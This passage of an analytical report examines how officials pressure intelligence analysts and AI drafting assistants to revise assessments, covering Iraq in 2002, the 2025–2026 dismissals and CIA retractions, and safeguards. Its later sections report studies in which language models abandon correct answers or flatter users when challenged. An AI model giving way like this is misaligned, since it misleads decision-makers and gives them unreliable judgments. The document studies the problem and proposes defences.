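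Readers couldn't tell from such a notice how many drafts someone had rejected. The notice would also become less informative as AI use spreads. If the CIA puts its AI coworkers into every analytic platform, as Ellis expects, the same notice could appear on a paper whose grammar an assistant had corrected and on one whose main judgment had changed after five objections.

The directive's policy section contains no explicit rule on storing chats. The directive also requires systems that agencies can audit, and data that they can trace between inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". A prompt is an input, so one could read this as a reason to keep prompts, but the requirement appears in a passage about handling restrictions on data.

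Rules on sources are more definite but cover less. ODNI's 2015 *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires an agency to keep a copy of any short-lived source that a paper cites, such as a chat transcript, for at least a year. If the paper has a stated period of validity, as a National Intelligence Estimate does, the agency must keep the copy for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. Federal News Network reported that ODNI issued a standard in December 2024 on citing public and commercial information, including AI services. Pangea Research describes it as the first to set citation requirements for generative AI.

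These rules should help when an assistant supplies a fact, but they are much less likely to help when it changes "probably not" to "possibly", because an analyst doesn't normally cite the tool that reworded her sentence. The sourcing directive requires agencies to keep the finished paper and any less sensitive versions made from it. An investigator could therefore still compare the caveats in those versions, as Wald did with the classified and public papers on Iraq, but she might have no earlier drafts.

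### When the record is thinner or fuller

Public documents don't show whether the CIA's assistants on classified systems log every prompt, whether analysts can switch the logging off, or how long the logs last. Intelligence agencies have strong reasons to watch their own networks for leaks, and the National Archives notes that agencies may keep a trail of everything employees do on work devices. Security logs could therefore be fuller than records law requires. But an ombudsman or a congressional committee would still have to know that a log existed and persuade the agency to release it, and Levin didn't get the two binders even though he knew about them.

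The table compares what an investigator could expect in different circumstances.

| How the questioning takes place | Written evidence | Possible witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| In conversation with an analyst | The paper, circulated drafts and any notes | The customer, the analyst and her colleagues |
| By email to several officials | The requests and perhaps the drafts | Every sender and recipient |
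| In an agency assistant, with a log that investigators can read | Every prompt and draft, in order | The user |
| In an agency assistant, without a surviving log | The finished paper, perhaps with a notice that AI was involved | The user |
| In a personal account | The finished text and whatever the user or company kept | The user |

Questioning probably leaves the least record when one person can both question the assistant and issue the paper, as a manager might with a short memo that needs no coordination. A customer outside the agency can get a rewritten assessment from a chatbot, but he needs someone inside to endorse it before he can present it as the agencies' view. With a chatbot, Kent could have produced a memo reflecting "basic common sense" by himself in a few minutes, but he would still have had to ask Collins to have the National Intelligence Council issue it.

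## Which safeguards let officials ask again without bending the answer?

A good safeguard makes an analyst or a drafting assistant less likely to drop a right answer but no less likely to correct a wrong one. For analysts, the protections that followed the Iraq failure mostly set standards and open routes for complaint. They did not stop senior officials from removing intelligence officers and withdrawing papers in 2025 and 2026. For drafting assistants, an instruction to put accuracy first has done best in tests. Challenging every draft equally should also help, though the evidence for that is mostly arithmetic.

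### Ombudsmen, standards and a record of dissent

In 2002 analysts could complain to the CIA's ombudsman, but the complaint about the June paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda came only after officials had received the paper. An ombudsman acts after the fact, so he protects a judgment mainly by making managers expect a complaint.

The CIA ombudsman's office is now established by law. The U.S. Code's *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity* requires a procedure for complaints about politicization and a yearly survey of CIA staff. If the CIA had run regular surveys before 2002, the Senate committee could have compared the Iraq analysts' complaints with the results. But the director appoints the ombudsman, so an analyst who thinks the pressure comes from the director has to complain to the director's appointee.

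Congress created a wider set of protections in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act requires the Director of National Intelligence to assign someone to check that papers are objective and independent of political considerations, and to name a person analysts can approach about bias. That person, the IC Analytic Ombudsman, once reviewed complaints about analysis of threats to elections and found altered methods and inconsistent definitions. Zulauf, a former ombudsperson, writes in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* that objectivity depends on formal processes and sometimes on "personal courage".

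The analytic standards in Directive 203, which followed the act, are closer to analysts' daily work. An ODNI survey form lists objectivity and independence from political consideration among them. The directive requires analysts to describe how good their sources are and to separate evidence from assumptions. In the militia example, the analyst who deleted the warning about the source would have broken the rule on sources, although her main judgment stayed the same. In 2002 that rule would have required the drafters to tell readers how much the biological weapons judgment depended on Curveball.

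The rules for National Intelligence Estimates also changed. In 2005 Michael Hayden, the deputy director of national intelligence, told Congress that any agency whose sources supported part of an estimate now had to tell the other agencies how confident it was in those sources. As head of the National Security Agency, he had endorsed the Iraq estimate with limited knowledge of the other agencies' sources. Wald thinks that if the CIA had disclosed its limited contact with Curveball, the estimate might have reached a different conclusion or at least sounded less certain. The rule lets an official who asks again examine the source, which helps the analyst defend a sound judgment and helps the official find a bad one.

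But standards need to be enforced. In a 2015 survey at Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, over 65 percent of respondents believed that their analysis had been suppressed or distorted, even though the directive had been in force for eight years (The Intercept, 2024). They blamed several things, including ordinary editorial disagreement, so the figure doesn't measure politicization alone.

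Recorded dissent lets readers see a right answer even when most agencies reject it. The October 2002 estimate included the State Department's dissent on the nuclear programme and the Energy Department's doubts about the tubes. But the option to dissent didn't help when Energy chose to vote with the majority on the programme itself, or when managers left the disagreement out of the June paper. Wald suggests that agencies systematically keep an internal record of serious disputes between analysts and their superiors, for ombudsmen and investigators to consult. In 2002 such a record could have shown why the CIA accepted sixteen of the changes that Feith's staff wanted. It could also expose dissenters to the managers they disagreed with.

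Analysts also need a superior who will end the questioning. A columnist whom Wald quotes reports that the vice president's aides kept asking about the alleged Prague meeting until John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, told them, "I'm not going back to the well on this." The account is second-hand. A refusal like this protects a right answer and does little harm if the analysts have checked the evidence and the official has brought nothing new. McLaughlin could still have considered new evidence, such as a photograph.

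### A higher standard of proof for war

Wald would demand more evidence for a finding that will almost certainly lead to an international crisis or war, a suggestion she calls her most controversial. She objects that analysts use the same standard for every paper, whether it informs a routine operation or a decision to go to war. She points out that courts require stronger evidence when the consequences of an error are more serious. Police need only reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly in the street, but they need probable cause for an arrest. A civil claimant must show that his claim is more likely true than not, and a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

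The rule would have mattered most for the assessments of Iraq's weapons. Under a higher standard, the agencies might have written that they suspected biological and nuclear programmes but could establish neither, because the biological case depended so much on Curveball and the nuclear case on the aluminium tubes. The rule would have changed little on al-Qaeda, because the analysts had already declined to conclude that it was allied with Iraq.

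However, if analysts wrongly believe that a country has no weapons, the rule's higher standard of proof makes it harder for new evidence to change their minds. The CIA's mistaken view of arms shipments through Sihanoukville is an example of this danger. Analysts who did not want to give the military an excuse to expand the war in effect privately applied a higher standard of proof.

Wald's standard would at least be open and known to customers in advance. Analysts could reduce the danger by reporting their actual confidence alongside the standard. A paper might put the chance of a weapons programme at 75 percent and add that this falls short of what a finding for war requires. Officials could still act on the 75 percent, but they couldn't present the programme as established. Somebody would also have to decide which papers might lead to war, which was obvious in October 2002 but often won't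 be.

### How the protections fared in 2025 and 2026

The protections depend on senior officials choosing to respect them. In 2021 Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, promised analysts that she would not retaliate if they told her things she didn't want to hear (quoted in Zulauf). Her promise could not bind her successors, and in 2025 Tulsi Gabbard removed Michael Collins and his deputy after the dispute over the Venezuelan gang.

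Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and the loss of security clearances are teaching intelligence officers to stay silent. She saw some of these events from inside, as a CIA analytic leader and a member of the National Security Council staff under both Biden and Trump. According to Curlee, in July 2026 the White House also declassified selected raw reports to back claims about election interference that the agencies' finished analysis did not support. Feith's 2002 briefing also used raw reports without the analysts' judgment.

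The CIA's own action in February 2026 is harder to classify. Its director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or "substantive revision" of 19 papers from the previous decade. He said they fell short of the agency's standards of impartiality, and the agency said they had "failed to be independent of political consideration", according to Anews' *CIA retracts or revises 19 intelligence assessments* (2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel from outside the agencies, had picked the 19 out of hundreds. An internal review led by deputy director Michael Ellis agreed with the board, according to Lyngaas's *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (2026).

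The CIA withdrew 17 intelligence reports completely and sent two for revision. It published redacted versions of three, which concerned women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. Administrations of both parties, including Trump's first, had issued the reports. A senior CIA official told journalists that the reports covered inappropriate topics and sometimes relied on biased sources, according to The Independent's *Trump’s CIA pulls 19 intelligence reports*. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had been sending such papers back for years because they contained no intelligence.

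Biased sourcing would be a good reason to reopen a paper, because another analyst can check the sources. The complaint about topics concerns what analysts should study, not whether they were right. Brian O'Neill, a retired senior officer of the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, read the three published papers and found clear judgments, cited reporting and no policy advice. In *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, published in The Contrarian, he accepts that internal reviews are routine but objects to a public one that seems designed to settle a political argument. He expects analysts to learn which judgments bring punishment and to avoid them. Senator Mark Warner objected that a politically appointed board appeared to be dictating what analysis was acceptable.

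O'Neill could judge only three of the nineteen papers, and he is a critic of the administration. But the CIA has published too little to support its own case. A fair review would test papers the administration likes as rigorously as those it dislikes. A senior administration official told the New York Times that most of the other withdrawn papers concerned diversity, equity and inclusion, a subject the administration opposes. Outsiders can't see which papers the board passed, or why. The case also shows how an official can use a standard against the people it was meant to protect, because "independent of political consideration" is the analysts' own rule. A Council on Foreign Relations article describes both political sides complaining that analysis is politicized, so more such disputes seem likely.

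In July 2026 Shane Harris reported in The Atlantic on the ombudsman's latest survey. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes his finding that the number of CIA employees worried about political influence on analysis had risen significantly since Trump's return to office. Several people described the results to Harris, but the agency hasn't published them. He could not establish how many employees had answered the voluntary survey, and worried employees may have been more likely to respond.

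Most of those who did respond were satisfied with their immediate managers, according to Al Jazeera's *قلق داخل "سي آي إيه" من تسييس التقارير الاستخباراتية في عهد ترمب*, an Arabic account of Harris's article. They directed much of their criticism at Gabbard, for the Venezuela dismissals and for withdrawing clearances from dozens of current and former officials. The article also cites the dismissal of General Jeffrey Kruse, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, after a preliminary report that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Trump had said the sites were destroyed. A CIA spokeswoman replied that the agency was committed to giving policymakers independent analysis.

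The survey measures worry and doesn't show that anyone changed a judgment. It does show that the ombudsman's office still does part of its job, and Harris expected the results to go to Congress. The protections closest to the analysts seem to have lasted better than those that depended on agency heads. If the dismissals have an effect, they will make a right but unwelcome answer riskier to defend, and they do nothing to help anyone correct a wrong one.

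### Asking a drafting assistant for a reason

The people who set up a drafting assistant could tell it to reopen a judgment only when the user supplies new evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues illustrate the rule with a team lead who insists that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The assistant should hold its position if he only keeps insisting, but change it if he produces a verified message in which the colleague admits missing the deadline on purpose.

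Telling a model not to change its answer without a reason doesn't always work. When Lee gave Qwen3-4B that instruction, its cave rate went from 7.9 to 7.3 percent and its correction rate from 13.4 to 14.2 percent, but neither change was a measurable effect. The model could reply in only a few sentences.

A strict version of the rule would also prevent useful corrections. When given room to reason, the same model corrected many of its mistakes after a challenge that offered no evidence. A better rule would allow one full re-examination on request and require evidence after that. Officials could apply the same rule to analysts, who also overlook things on a first reading.

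An official can get around the rule by pasting in any report. Tran's experiments, in which irrelevant sentences made models abandon right answers, suggest that this would sometimes work. The assistant should therefore have to name the sentence in the report that justifies the change, though it could still cite one that doesn't.

### Challenging the welcome answers too

John Bolton, a senior State Department official, was accused of one-sidedness in 2005. According to Wald's summary, he wanted analysts to be told only to offer more evidence for his speeches, not to refute them. Anyone can give a drafting assistant the same instruction in one sentence.

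Lee challenged every answer, right or wrong, so those results show the effect of even-handed questioning. The table compares this with one-sided questioning, using Lee's rates for Qwen3-4B with long replies and the earlier accuracy model, in which the customer's preferred answer is right half the time.

| Which answers the customer challenges | Accuracy | Agreement with the customer |
|---|---|---|
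| None | 66% | 50% |
| Unwelcome answers, once | 69% | 62% |
| Unwelcome answers, up to five times | 65% | 83% |
| Every answer, once | 72% | 50% |

Challenging every answer equally gives the highest accuracy and adds no tilt. The gain in accuracy depends on the model correcting itself well. With short replies, challenging every answer would slightly lower accuracy but still add no tilt.

Few officials will challenge a paper they like, so the software would have to do it. An agency could have the assistant send itself the same challenge after every first draft, before anyone sees it. The 72 percent figure comes from a small model answering exam questions, and whether the method helps with intelligence papers remains to be tested.

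### Asking again in a fresh session

Restarting a chat clears the official's earlier objections but lets him keep restarting until he gets the draft he wants. Suppose again that one draft in ten says "possibly" and the rest say "probably not". If he opens five sessions and picks the draft he prefers, he has a 41 percent chance of finding a "possibly". If he commits in advance to accepting the majority answer from five sessions, his chance of getting "possibly" falls below 1 percent.

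The majority rule keeps the model's usual answer whether or not it is right. If nine drafts in ten contain the same mistake, more sessions will only repeat it, and Tran's fresh conversations corrected none of the mistakes that had survived a first request. Fresh sessions are therefore useful for checking whether an answer is stable, but they are a poor test of whether it is true.

### Instructions and training

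Instructions have the strongest measured results. In the FIGS tests, telling models to put accuracy first cut the share of conversations in which they gave in to pressure alone from 33 to 5 percent, averaged over eight models. The instruction also made the models colder toward users who had shared something personal.

Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a third prompt that kept the rules about holding a position but asked for proportionate warmth. Overall sycophancy failures fell from 64 to 25 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 55 to 28 for GLM 5.3, from 42 to 19 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 27 to 8 for GPT-6 Astra. Failures to respond properly to what users had shared stayed at or below their original level. The prompt that put accuracy first still had sycophancy failure rates 5 to 18 points lower than the new one. They tuned the new prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so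 it may do less well elsewhere.

An agency would probably prefer the colder prompt, since a minister doesn't need comfort from an assessment. But a user may be able to override an instruction, and Balani and Panda found that an instruction aimed at honesty can remove hedging words from the answer.

Training against sycophancy would be harder for a user to undo. Lee cites Wei and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning models on artificial examples. Pulipaka and colleagues think no training-stage fix is established yet, citing two 2026 studies in which models trained on carefully filtered data were still sycophantic. They also ask developers not to train on FIGS, because a model could learn to satisfy the judge's reading of the ten rules in FIGS without becoming more honest.

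A model can't selectively keep its right answers unless it can tell which ones they are, and Lee's experiment shows how difficult that is. Changing Qwen3-4B's internal activity to make it keep its answers also stopped nearly all correction, so Lee tried making the change only when a separate signal suggested that the first answer was right. The best signals ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 81 percent of the time, but the method raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, the same method raised accuracy by 6.9 points.

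### A log that ties each change to a reason

An agency could keep a log of its drafting assistant's work even where records law allows it to delete one. The most useful log would give a reason for each change in the text. If "probably not" became "possibly", the log would show the message that came before the change and the report the assistant relied on, or "none" if there was no report. A reviewer could then look only at the changes marked "none" and count how many favoured the official's view.

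A log of requests can deter an official who knows that someone will read it, and it lets an agency measure whether the other safeguards work, but it doesn't stop a model from changing its answer. The log's effect on analysts depends on who reads it. An analyst who asks an assistant for the best case against the president's position is doing her job, but after the dismissals of 2025 she might not want her director to see the request. The ombudsman would be a better keeper of the log than her managers, though the director appoints him too.

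### When the official is right

An assistant that never changes its answers will keep the right ones, but it cannot correct a real error that an official has spotted. Lee produced such a model by accident. When OLMo-2 had to respond to the challenge without writing anything first, it kept every answer, right and wrong. When it could write first, it changed some answers of both kinds and ended up slightly more accurate.

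None of the models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested refused to change its judgment when the user gave a good reason, but an official may have a reason that he can't document, such as the minister's tip from a foreign counterpart about a convoy. The assistant could add a line saying that the minister's office has heard of a convoy from a foreign official, lower its confidence slightly and only once, and record why. It would then neither ignore the official for lack of a report nor change its judgment on his word alone, and the analysts who read the draft would know to look for a convoy.
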